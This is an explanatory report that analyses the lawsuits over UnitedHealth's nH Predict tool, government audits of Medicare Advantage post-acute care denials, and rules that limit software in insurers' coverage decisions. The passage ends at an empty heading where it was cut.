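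In the plaintiffs' own cases, the independent reviewers often agreed with the insurer. Carol Clemens lost her appeal in December 2023 while still unable to eat solid food or walk unaided. She went home on 3 January, fell three days later, and was in an emergency room with a brain bleed by 9 January. Frank Perry lost repeated appeals and kept falling. What happened to Clemens suggests that her reviewer may have been wrong. Still, these cases show that independent review does not always overturn the insurer's decisions.

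If the declarations are accurate, some of the denials also did not involve nH Predict. In November 2023, UnitedHealth refused Darlene Buckner prior authorisation for rehabilitation or nursing care after heart surgery. Coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for such requests six months earlier. Perry's first denial ended a stay in a rehabilitation hospital.

The alleged 1% target is harder to dismiss. For Walter's forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours, and nobody could manage a single stay that closely. The target makes more sense as an average across a coordinator's patients. If she had 20 patients, each forecast to stay 17 days, their stays could exceed the forecasts by a total of 3.4 days. One patient who stayed five days past the forecast would put her over that limit, unless others left early.

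A target like that would make the two accounts, "the software denied care" and "doctors decide," less contradictory than they look, though neither would describe the process well. Physicians could make every denial honestly and without seeing a forecast, while coordinators under pressure to match the forecast decided which patients came up for review, and when.

UnitedHealth has described its use of nH Predict in more detail over time. In February 2025 it called the claims "unfounded allegations" and insisted that medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). That month Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota recorded in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the company "denies any use of nH Predict", which may have been shorthand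 for its use in coverage decisions. A year later the company filed the declarations, which describe how coordinators use the tool every day.

### Why most of the claims failed

Patients must normally finish Medicare's own appeals before suing a Medicare Advantage plan. None of the plaintiffs had, but Tunheim waived the requirement because patients who give up treatment while they appeal can suffer harm that no later payment repairs, and because the plaintiffs had alleged that UnitedHealth made the appeals impossible to finish. They said that it sent a new denial after each successful appeal and paid the few claims that got near the last stage.

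Glennette Kell's case illustrates the alleged cycle. She injured her knee badly in August 2023, and a metal frame held her leg still after surgery. UnitedHealth ended her coverage after about two weeks. A reviewer ruled in her favour on 27 September, but the company had sent a second denial the day before. It denied her care again on 5 October, and this time the reviewer sided with the company. She paid about $10,000 to stay. UnitedHealth denies having such a policy. A judge must take the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true at this stage of a case, so the waiver is not a finding that those allegations are true.

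The second obstacle was pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides state law. All seven of the plaintiffs' claims rested on state law. Under the Medicare Act, federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans "supersede any State law or regulation" apart from laws on licensing and solvency. Until Congress changed the Act in 2003, the standards overrode only state laws that were inconsistent with them. Tunheim therefore asked whether each claim would regulate something the federal standards already cover, or would frustrate their purpose.

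Five claims against UnitedHealth failed because they overlapped with Medicare's rules. To decide whether the company had unjustly enriched itself, the court would have had to determine what care it owed, which those rules already define. The claims of insurance bad faith would have required the court to judge whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable. Laws in Oregon, Minnesota and California require insurers to evaluate claims individually and by reasonable standards, but Medicare has its own rules on how plans must make coverage decisions.

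The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on their care. A court can compare that statement with what the company did without deciding what Medicare requires.

Without that sentence, the patients might have had no way to challenge the method. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* points out that the people who hear Medicare appeals can restore one patient's benefits but cannot order an insurer to stop using a piece of software. Medicare can enforce its rules against a plan, but a patient can't make it do so.

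### A promise, not a duty of loyalty

Early in the complaint, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth breached fiduciary duties by putting its own interests above its members'. But none of their seven claims was for breach of fiduciary duty. The closest was insurance bad faith. Judge Tunheim accepted that bad faith might at first seem to concern only the insurer's motive, but he dismissed the claim because liability would also depend on whether the denials were reasonable.

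The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept its promise to have doctors make coverage decisions, which is separate from whether it was loyal to its patients. It could have kept the promise and still failed them if doctors made every denial themselves but leaned towards refusal to save the company money. If the software made every denial and each one was medically right, the company would have broken its promise, but no patient would have lost care that the plan owed.

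The process described in UnitedHealth's declarations falls between these cases. Coordinators are nurses and therapists, so they presumably count as clinical staff. If a coordinator picks a review date after seeing the forecast and a physician then denies coverage, a court could find that clinical staff and physicians made the decision, however strongly the forecast influenced its timing. Insurers could also remove much of the basis for a case like this one by rewriting the promise in their plan documents to tell members to expect the use of software in coverage decisions.

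The good faith claim might have made loyalty an issue in the case again, and UnitedHealth tried to limit it. In March 2025, a lawyer for the company wrote to Tunheim asking for permission to seek reconsideration or clarification of the ruling (Pappas, 2025). On 2 June, Tunheim declined to reconsider but confirmed that both surviving claims cover only breaches of the terms in the plan documents.

### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

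The narrow legal question led to a long dispute over evidence. UnitedHealth asked the court to limit discovery at first to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases, and to delay the rest until it had ruled on that question. The court refused on 8 September 2025 because splitting discovery would cause delay and duplicate work, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

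The parties kept arguing over what the plaintiffs could see. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota settled most of the dispute in her *Order* (2026) of 9 March 2026.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Its design goals, expected benefits and developers' names, and documents that discuss or analyse it | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
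| Claims handling | Policies and training for skilled nursing stays since January 2017 | The same for rehabilitation and long-term acute hospitals |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to deal with post-acute claims, and any projected savings on them | The group's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline of post-acute coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of naviHealth's other employees |
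| Oversight | Documents and membership of its AI Review Board, and government investigations of the tool | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

UnitedHealth had argued that seeking profit is normal for a business and proves nothing about a contract, but Elkins ordered the company to hand over its projections of savings on post-acute care. If UnitedHealth bought naviHealth expecting fewer nursing-home days, those projections should show how many fewer, and perhaps whether it expected the savings to come from better discharge planning or from more denials. The staff records should show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to employees who missed it.

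The order also covers the period before UnitedHealth used the tool. The company objected that records from 2017 and 2018 were irrelevant. Elkins replied that a change in the company's practices after it adopted nH Predict could be circumstantial evidence of a breach, and cited a Senate report on the rise in UnitedHealth's denials.

Withholding the source code and data makes sense in a contract case, because how the software works doesn't affect whether a promise that people would make the decisions was kept. In a case about loyalty, the code and data would be central, because an expert would want to run old cases through the tool to see whether most of its errors were predictions of stays that were too short, and whether the errors grew after an insurer bought the company that made it. The plaintiffs can't run that test with design documents.

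UnitedHealth had produced over 5,500 documents by February. The judge gave it an extra month, until 29 April, to deliver the rest after it told the court that some records went back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. These documents go to the other side's lawyers, and the public normally sees only what a party later files in court.

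### How much the promise was worth

The plaintiffs' main measure of loss is what they overpaid for their insurance. They argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that members paid for a plan in which clinicians would decide, and that a plan in which software decides is worth less. Kell paid $130 a month. If the promise that clinicians would decide accounted for 5% of the plan's value to her, she overpaid by $6.50 a month, far less than the roughly $10,000 she spent on the nursing home. As an alternative, the plaintiffs have asked for damages arising from the breaches themselves.

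In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group responded with its *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), which sought to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine. This doctrine generally stops customers from recovering damages by arguing that a price a company filed with a regulator was too high. Medicare Advantage premiums are based on the bids that plans submit to Medicare. The plaintiffs objected that the defence was more than a year late, but Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to raise it on 1 September, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). She did not decide whether it would succeed. The plaintiffs cite an earlier Minnesota case in which the doctrine did not protect a company that had never told the regulator about the practice in dispute.

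As part of the argument over premiums, the plaintiffs have asked for UnitedHealth's Medicare bids since 2017, including the data behind its estimates of post-acute care. Those estimates could be more useful than the premiums themselves, because they would show how many nursing-home days the company expected to pay for, and so whether it passed on any savings from shorter stays through lower bids or kept them. As of August, the two sides were still fighting over how much of the bids UnitedHealth had to produce.

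### The Humana and Cigna suits

naviHealth also manages post-acute care for other insurers. Members of Humana's Medicare Advantage plans sued that company over nH Predict in a federal court in Kentucky on 12 December 2023. The same Medicare Act applies, so they face the same problem of pre-emption. The judge has dismissed part of their case and let the rest continue, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order*. Humana does not own naviHealth, but it too saves money when a stay ends early, so the conflict of interest doesn't depend on who owns the software.

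The suit against Cigna, filed in California on 24 July 2023, concerns PxDx, a program that checks whether the procedure on a claim matches a diagnosis for which Cigna accepts it. Unlike nH Predict, PxDx makes no forecast about a patient. The plaintiffs allege that after this check, Cigna's doctors rejected claims without really examining them. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists briefing in the case as ongoing.

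Both disputes depend on how much a doctor's signature means. But many people with Cigna insurance get it through an employer, and federal law requires those who run employer health plans to act solely in the members' interest. Plaintiffs suing under that law could raise the question of loyalty directly, which the UnitedHealth plaintiffs cannot do.

### What would show that the forecasts drove denials

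The plaintiffs must next persuade the court to let them represent other patients. They propose a class of members who lost benefits because of UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict. To identify who belongs to the class, the court would need to know which denials the tool caused, which is the main fact in dispute. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent the class and a date of about 6 December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. In September she moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told both sides to propose new dates for the other steps. Three plaintiffs, Clemens, Perry and William Hull, have died since their lawyers filed the amended complaint.

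Sworn testimony could settle some of the dispute. Medical directors can say whether they saw a forecast before they denied coverage, and coordinators can say what happened when their patients stayed longer than forecast. Their evaluations and pay records can support or contradict their testimony. But people are poor judges of what influenced them, so a medical director who glanced at a forecast may sincerely but wrongly believe it made no difference.

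The claims data could provide a better test if the experts can match each patient's forecast with the day her coverage ended. Because an accurate forecast would also fall close to that day, the test would depend on patients whose condition changed after the forecast, for example because a wound became infected. If their coverage still tended to end near the original date, clinical judgement would be a poor explanation for the timing. Later end dates, in line with their slower recovery, would support UnitedHealth.

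Comparing denials before and after July 2019 would not clearly show nH Predict's effect, because UnitedHealth's plans started using it on the same day that naviHealth's coordinators, physicians and procedures took over, and any of these could have caused a rise. The company's decision to stop using the tool for prior authorisation allows a better comparison, because naviHealth kept reviewing those requests without it. If refusals of nursing-home care fell after May 2023 while the patients stayed much the same, the tool had probably influenced those decisions to some extent. But Medicare also issued new coverage rules that spring, so an expert would have to separate their effect from the tool's.

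## What government audits of coverage denials show

Government investigators have examined whole insurers, using records that the companies do not have to publish, while the lawsuits focus on the treatment of a few named patients. The HHS Office of Inspector General re-examined denials from 2019, Senate staff collected denial rates and internal documents for 2019 to 2022, and the inspector general then counted the decisions of 19 insurers in June 2024. Almost all of this evidence concerns prior authorisation.

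### Checking denials against Medicare's rules

For its 2022 report, the HHS Office of Inspector General had reviewers with no stake in the outcome check Medicare Advantage insurers' denials. It drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, and 247 of them qualified for review. Specialists in billing codes compared the requests with Medicare's coverage rules. If a case depended on medical need, a physician read the patient's records. One physician could uphold a denial, but three had to agree that the insurer had refused necessary care, so the process probably tended to favour the insurer in close cases.

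An estimated 13% of the denials (margin of error 9% to 19%) were for requests that met Medicare's rules, or about 1,600 denials in one week. Insurers had denied 5% of all prior authorisation requests in 2018. If that rate held, about 7 in every 1,000 requests met Medicare's rules but were denied. Three months later, insurers had reversed only about a fifth of these denials.

Some insurers had applied criteria that Medicare does not have. One refused a walker to a 76-year-old at risk of falling because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Others asked for documents that were already in the file. Post-acute care was one of the three most prominent services in these denials. One insurer offered home visits instead of a skilled nursing facility to a patient who had bedsores and a skin infection and could stand for only a few minutes. It reversed the decision on appeal.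 At the time, traditional Medicare paid an average of $11,592 for a stay in such a facility and $3,089 for home health care.

The inspector general did not call all of these denials improper. The Medicare agency, CMS, allowed insurers to use extra criteria that did not "contradict" its own, but had not explained what counted as a contradiction.

Independent review of this kind provides a baseline for judging whether an insurer is disloyal to patients. But the reviewers read only denials, so they could not tell whether insurers also approved many requests they should have refused. Mistakes in both directions would look more like carelessness than disloyalty. The sample was also too small to give a separate rate for post-acute care.

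### Denial rates at the three largest insurers

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) gives denial rates for each type of post-acute facility. The subcommittee's majority staff, working for Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote it from more than 280,000 pages of documents that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna, provided. The staff chose which documents to quote, and the companies' replies appear mostly in footnotes, so the report is best read as one side's account, although the denial rates come from the companies' own data.

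Inpatient rehabilitation hospitals provide intensive therapy, for example after a stroke. Long-term acute care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions for an average of more than 25 days. In 2023 traditional Medicare paid an average of $43,000 for a long-term acute care stay, $24,000 for a rehabilitation stay and $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, according to MedPAC figures that KFF cites.

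| Share of requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UnitedHealthcare** | | | | |
| Skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| **Humana** | | | | |
| Skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| Long-term acute | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
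| **CVS** | | | | |
| Skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| Rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| Long-term acute | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare denied about 3,000 requests for skilled nursing in 2019 and about 34,000 in 2022. Its denial rate for all services combined rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. Medicare collected only the combined figure, so a regulator would have seen almost no sign of the increase in skilled nursing denials.

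The Senate staff link the rise to naviHealth and describe 2022 as the first full year in which it managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare, which would mean the skilled nursing denial rate had already tripled before naviHealth took over. UnitedHealth stated in court filings that naviHealth took over in July 2019. If so, nearly all of the rise came afterwards. Humana had used naviHealth for some post-acute care since 2017, yet it denied a smaller share of skilled nursing requests in 2022 than in 2019.

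### Automation and pressure on reviewers

All three insurers told the subcommittee that their software could approve a request but only clinicians could deny one. UnitedHealthcare's records suggest that such software can still raise the number of denials. In early 2021 the company tested a model that automatically approved some requests for procedures and left the rest for staff. According to the minutes of an internal committee, reviewers worked faster and denied more requests. The committee heard that reviewers were finding evidence against approval that the original review had missed. If so, the extra denials may have been correct, but a tool better at finding reasons to refuse than reasons to approve would produce the same result. The Senate staff link the model to the rise in post-acute denials only by its timing.

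CVS's documents show that in October 2022 the company estimated that automating up to 174,000 approvals of inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. It valued 225,000 denials at $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. Both estimates cover all of its insurance business, not only Medicare Advantage.

In 2019 CVS tested a model that approved admissions when it predicted that approval was likely. CVS counted an approval as a "mistake" if its staff thought the company should have denied the request. On Medicare Advantage requests, a stricter setting had a mistake rate of 1.5% and saved the company a net $3.6 million. A more generous setting lost the company more than $400,000 because the mistake rate rose to 2.1%. In post-acute care the mistake rate was 5.2% even at the stricter setting, and a later presentation suggested automatically approving only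 2% of those requests.

This is close to the theoretical case of a small weight on the firm's margin. The calculation weighed staff time saved against the cost of approving too much. According to the Senate staff, it did not include the burden of delay on patients with sound requests who had to wait for a human reviewer. CVS did not use the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities.

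Reviewers also faced pressure that had little to do with software. In January 2022, a senior CVS employee listed the rate at which cases went to doctors as a goal for the year. Senate staff interpreted the boss's reply as tying success to how often those doctors denied coverage. If that interpretation is right, a doctor who approved most of her cases would make the referrals look unnecessary.

In late 2021, Humana held two training sessions on long-term acute care hospitals, each for more than 100 reviewers. The material followed commonly used guidelines but stressed that the hospitals were a "high cost intervention", and the correct answer in both sample cases was denial. Humana's denial rate for these hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, according to the Senate staff. Much of that increase was a rebound from the pandemic, when Humana had suspended some of its requirements, and the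 2022 rate was only four percentage points above the 2019 rate. The staff found no evidence that predictive software caused the increase.

### Nineteen insurers in June 2024

The inspector general's next two reports cover far more patients but examine each decision less closely. They count requests, denials and appeals at 19 companies that insure 29.3 million people, or 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in post-acute and long-term care.

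In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), HHS OIG found that the insurers it examined denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials appealed. The contractor naviHealth handled half of the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers decided requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed.

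Insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% from everyone else. Reviewers may more readily assume that these residents can manage with the ordinary care they already receive, but the inspector general did not determine the reason for the difference and asked CMS to look into it.

Denial rates were much higher for long-term acute care and rehabilitation hospitals, which the inspector general covered in *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care and 68% for rehabilitation, according to the Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Insurers' own staff and other contractors had lower denial rates for both. Among the three largest insurers, CVS refused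 the highest share of requests for long-term acute care, at 80%, and UnitedHealth the highest share for rehabilitation, at 66%. The 16 smaller companies refused 42% of requests for long-term acute care and 41% for rehabilitation.

### How many of the denials were wrong

The 95% figure covers only the denials that were appealed. More than four in five were not, so it does not mean that 95% of all denials were wrong. The table applies the overall rates KFF reports from the two studies to 1,000 requests for each type of facility.

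| Per 1,000 requests | Skilled nursing | Rehabilitation | Long-term acute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 120 | 540 | 650 |
| Appealed | 22 | 167 | 234 |
| Overturned | 21 | 72 | 84 |
| Never appealed | 98 | 373 | 416 |
| Overturned, as a share of all denials | 17% | 13% | 13% |

In skilled nursing, patients appealed 22 of 120 denials, and insurers overturned 21 of those 22, or 95%. Nobody tested the other 98. The share of all 120 denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if those 98 were all right, to 99%, if they were all wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the share below 95%. But some patients with equally strong cases will have been too ill to appeal, or had nobody to do it for them.

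Even the 17% is uncertain, because a reversal does not prove that the first decision was wrong. The hospital may have sent records that the first reviewer lacked. In an article by Patrick Connole, the health policy researcher Miranda Yaver gives billing-code errors and changes in the patient's condition as other possible reasons, and suggests that insurers should have to explain each reversal. The insurers' trade group, AHIP, told Becker's that the inspector general had disregarded missing documents and other administrative reasons for denials. That is a fair objection to counting every reversal as an error, although the 2022 review found that insurers had demanded documents they already had.

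Insurers may also reverse denials for reasons unrelated to the patient. If an independent reviewer overturns a denial at the next stage of appeal, the plan's public quality rating can fall. KFF suggests that insurers may therefore prefer to reverse the few denials that people appeal. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed skilled nursing denials, so either it grants these appeals almost automatically or its first reviewers often refuse patients who plainly qualify.

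The 2022 review doesn't establish how many of the 120 skilled nursing denials were wrong. If its 13% error rate applied to them, 16 would be wrong, fewer than the 21 that insurers overturned. But in that review, insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrong denials after three months. If the 21 reversals here were also a fifth of the wrong denials, the total would be about 100. The review covered other services in a different year, so neither estimate is very reliable, and the gap between them shows that appeals data are a poor guide to how many denials were wrong.

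An insurer can also lower its overturn rate without improving its decisions. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal. The group's stated aim was to make "the correct decision early in the process". If the company corrected only the denials it expected patients to appeal, appeals and reversals would both fall, but patients unlikely to appeal would be no better off.

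The overturn rate is also a poor guide to where the problem is largest. It is far lower for the two kinds of hospital than for skilled nursing. But insurers deny so many of the hospital requests that a patient who makes one is three to four times as likely as a patient requesting skilled nursing to receive a denial that the insurer later reverses.

### What a denial costs the patient

A first denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, according to KFF. Patients often spend those days in the hospital, and many plans charge them for each day. Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the inspector general's warning that longer waits for rehabilitation after a brain injury are associated with poorer recovery, and that extra days in the hospital raise the risk of infections and falls.

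Wider research links prior authorisation to harm, though mostly in other kinds of care. Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Adverse effects of health plan prior authorization on clinical effectiveness*, reviewed 25 studies. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *A Call for 'Radical Collaboration'* (2026) highlights the review's findings on psychiatric illness, addiction and cancer. Eleven studies in behavioural health linked prior authorisation to interrupted treatment, more relapses and worse outcomes. Murphy and colleagues set out to find evidence of harm, so their review cannot show whether the harm outweighs any benefit from avoiding unnecessary treatment.

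CVS told Becker's that prior authorisation supports "safe, effective and affordable care", but the evidence for affordability is better than the evidence for safety. Prior authorisation reliably reduces use of the services it targets and spending on them, but much less is known about patients' outcomes, according to a guide by the research organisation AcademyHealth (2026). Some studies have found that Medicare Advantage patients did as well as or better than those in traditional Medicare, despite using less post-acute care. The Senate staff acknowledge this in a footnote, and add that such studies mostly use data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose.

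Doctors report much more harm. In the American Medical Association's latest survey, published in May 2026, 95% said that prior authorisation delays care, 92% that it worsens clinical outcomes, and 26% that it had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients. The association campaigns against the way insurers use prior authorisation, and its members do much of the paperwork. The December 2021 round of the survey questioned 1,004 doctors online, all of whom dealt with prior authorisation in a typical week (HealthDay, 2022).

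The survey measures what doctors believe happened, across all insurers and services. A doctor would answer yes to the question about serious events whether they had seen one in thousands of requests or saw one every month. The share answering yes was 34% in the 2021 survey, 24% in 2023, 29% in 2024 and 26% in the latest round, which doesn't suggest that harm is growing. The survey is reasonable evidence that serious harm sometimes follows a denial or delay, but it can't show how often this happens.

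### Separating the incentive from the algorithm

High denial rates are evidence against a piece of software only if it took part in the decisions. UnitedHealth has stated under oath that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation a year before the month that the inspector general studied, and that naviHealth does not use it for the two kinds of hospital where naviHealth's denial rates are highest. If these statements are accurate, something else caused those denials, perhaps the coverage criteria, the training of reviewers or other software.

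A January 2022 presentation about naviHealth complicates this account. It describes a coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient is still in hospital, "to determine optimal" placement afterwards. A forecast that pointed to a nursing facility could count against a request for a rehabilitation hospital, even if nobody used the tool inside rehabilitation hospitals. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that nH Predict determined admissions.

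The denial rates allow a rough before-and-after test of nH Predict, which the lawsuits still lack. UnitedHealthcare refused 12.6% of skilled nursing requests in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024, even though Medicare had tightened its coverage rules in the meantime. For rehabilitation and long-term acute care, where the company says it never used the tool, its denial rates fell from 71% to 66% and from 84% to 71%, respectively. One would expect the opposite pattern if nH Predict had been the main cause of refused admissions. However, the comparison is between a full year and a single month, and reviewers might have kept habits they learned while the tool was in use.

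Humana's training sessions show how an insurer can push reviewers towards denial without an algorithm, though there is no proof that they caused the later rise in denials. The payment system does not fully explain denials either. Every Medicare Advantage plan gains when it avoids paying for a stay, yet the 19 companies' denial rates for skilled nursing ranged from 0.4% to 23%. For-profit plans refused 13% of these requests and non-profit plans 8%, according to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people. Some of the difference may come from the patients or the paperwork, but the rest presumably reflects how each company chose to respond to the same incentive. The audits are therefore better evidence about the insurers than about the software they deploy.

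### Stays that end early

The lawsuits mainly concern stays that insurers stopped paying for partway through. The Senate's denial rates and the inspector general's 2026 figures cover admission, so they leave out these decisions. An insurer that approved nearly every admission and then cut stays short would look generous in both sets of data. An insurer that was strict about admission might have fewer stays to cut short, because it had already turned away the patients it expected to stay longest.

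In April 2021 CVS began using Post-Acute Analytics, an AI product that monitored patients in skilled nursing facilities to reduce spending on their care. CVS initially estimated savings of $10 million to $15 million, but by November it expected to save $77.3 million over three years. It ended the programme in 2023. The projection does not show how many days of care patients lost or whether they still needed them.

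In a July 2026 letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), Senator Blumenthal and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, asked UnitedHealthcare to provide the missing figures by 28 July. They asked how many patients in skilled nursing facilities had received a notice ending their coverage each year since 2023, how long those patients had been there, how many had appealed and won, and how soon the winners had received another notice. The last figure could be used to check the account of repeated denials given by Glennette Kell and the other plaintiffs.

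Their letter also overstates the case in places. It says that the disparities in denials "either endure or have grown worse", which fits UnitedHealthcare's skilled nursing rate but not its two hospital rates, which fell. It also says that the rise in the skilled nursing denial rate, from 12.6% to 12.9%, means thousands of extra denials a year, but at the 2022 volume of requests it would mean about 800.

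Regular reporting would make such letters less necessary. The inspector general recommended that CMS collect data on each prior authorisation request, including the type of service and the contractor involved. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. It has started a pilot to gather more detailed figures and expects to require them from 2027, though KFF warns that they will take several years to appear. Even then, prior authorisation figures may not capture notices that end coverage during a stay. CMS would need the date of each notice to measure those decisions, and would also need the tool's forecast to test a tool like nH Predict.

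## Rules for algorithms in coverage decisions

Medicare and at least nine states limit how insurers may use software to decide whether to cover care. Most of these rules require a clinician to make or check each denial, but they don't remove the insurer's financial gain from a denial. In January 2026, Medicare began paying technology companies a share of the money it saves when they deny coverage requests.

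### Medicare's rule for private plans

According to the law firm Reed Smith, CMS issued a rule for Medicare Advantage plans in April 2023 that applied to coverage from 1 January 2024. Plans may now write their own coverage criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and they must publish those criteria. CMS also addressed software in its commentary on the rule. According to McDermott's *CMS Releases Guidance on Coverage Criteria, Use of AI and More*, a plan must judge medical necessity from the specific patient's circumstances and may not rely on an algorithm that ignores them.

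Under that wording, an insurer could argue that nH Predict considers the individual because its forecasts start from facts about the patient. CMS explained the rule more fully in a February 2024 memo to the plans, apparently because of the lawsuits against them, according to Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*. Plans may use algorithms to assist with decisions. But a plan breaks the rules if its algorithm decides coverage from "a larger data set" instead of the patient's own medical history, doctor's recommendations or clinical notes, according to the memo as quoted by the AAMC, the association of US medical schools.

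One of the memo's examples closely matches Frances Walter's case. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in post-acute care, but it can't end her coverage based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess her and find that she no longer qualifies. Under this guidance, Walter's insurer would have needed a current assessment to end her coverage on day 17, and an appeal reviewer could have compared that assessment with notes showing that she could not dress herself.

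The rule therefore governs how a plan gets from a forecast to a denial. It does not change the fixed monthly payment that makes a shorter stay profitable, or restrict when the plan reviews a stay. A coordinator can still schedule a review based on the forecast, and a physician can then deny further coverage, without breaking the rule.

There is little evidence on whether the rule has reduced wrongful denials. UnitedHealth's coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, a month after CMS issued the rule. The timing is consistent with a response to the rule but does not prove one. Between 2022 and June 2024 the company's denial rate rose slightly for skilled nursing and fell for both kinds of hospital. The rule covered every Medicare Advantage plan from the same date, so researchers have no exempt plans for comparison. The denial rates also exclude stays that insurers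 cut short, the practice that the memo's example addresses most directly.

### State laws and their reach

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, allows only physicians and other qualified health professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary. The law covers reviews before, during and after treatment. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) lists the conditions for any software involved: it must use the patient's own history and circumstances, treat patients fairly, undergo periodic review for accuracy and be open to inspection by state agencies. The last condition could matter most, because an inspector with access to a tool might be able to run old cases through it and see whether its errors tend to favor the insurer or the patient, which the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth cannot do.

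Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws in 2025 against leaving denials to AI, and all four were in force by July 2026. Arizona's HB 2175 requires a health professional to review a request independently before the insurer denies it, and forbids the reviewer from relying solely on another source. A reviewer who sees the software's recommendation first and then agrees with it could probably meet both requirements.

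By April 2026, nine states had laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights, which cites KFF. Connecticut added rules in September for insurers that run its state employees' health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). Most of these measures are too new for there to be much evidence of their effects. Fines may not change much because large insurers can easily absorb them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results*.

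The state laws probably do not protect Medicare Advantage members at all, since the Medicare Act overrides most state regulation of those plans. Many employer plans are also exempt. The same InsuranceNewsNet article counts all 156 million people in employer plans as beyond state law, which seems too high. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, mainly shields plans in which the employer pays the claims itself, according to Becker's *Federal vs. state AI rules*, and states can still regulate the insurance policies that other employers buy.

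A federal executive order of December 2025 seeks to override most state AI laws, according to PYMNTS. The order cannot do that by itself, as the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* notes, but the threat of a Justice Department lawsuit puts pressure on states. The White House has since recommended that Congress override many state AI laws, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), but the recommendation has no legal effect unless Congress acts on it.

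### The WISeR model

Traditional Medicare has the opposite problem from Medicare Advantage, because doctors earn more by providing more care. To reduce waste, CMS launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which began on 1 January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. In its request for applications, CMS cited an estimate that waste accounts for 25% of all US health spending.

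Six companies, one for each state, use AI and clinical staff to review requests for Medicare coverage in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In the first year the reviews cover 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient, and the company should normally answer within three days. If she treats the patient without asking, the company reviews the claim before any payment, and Medicare may not pay her.

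The government's case has some merit. CMS chose services that it considers prone to fraud or waste, and WISeR does not change what Medicare covers. Patients who avoid a useless operation also avoid its risks. But savings may be small at first, because reviewing whether a patient needs a product does not lower its price. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the selected services, and that rising prices drive most of the growth.

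### What a company earns from a denial

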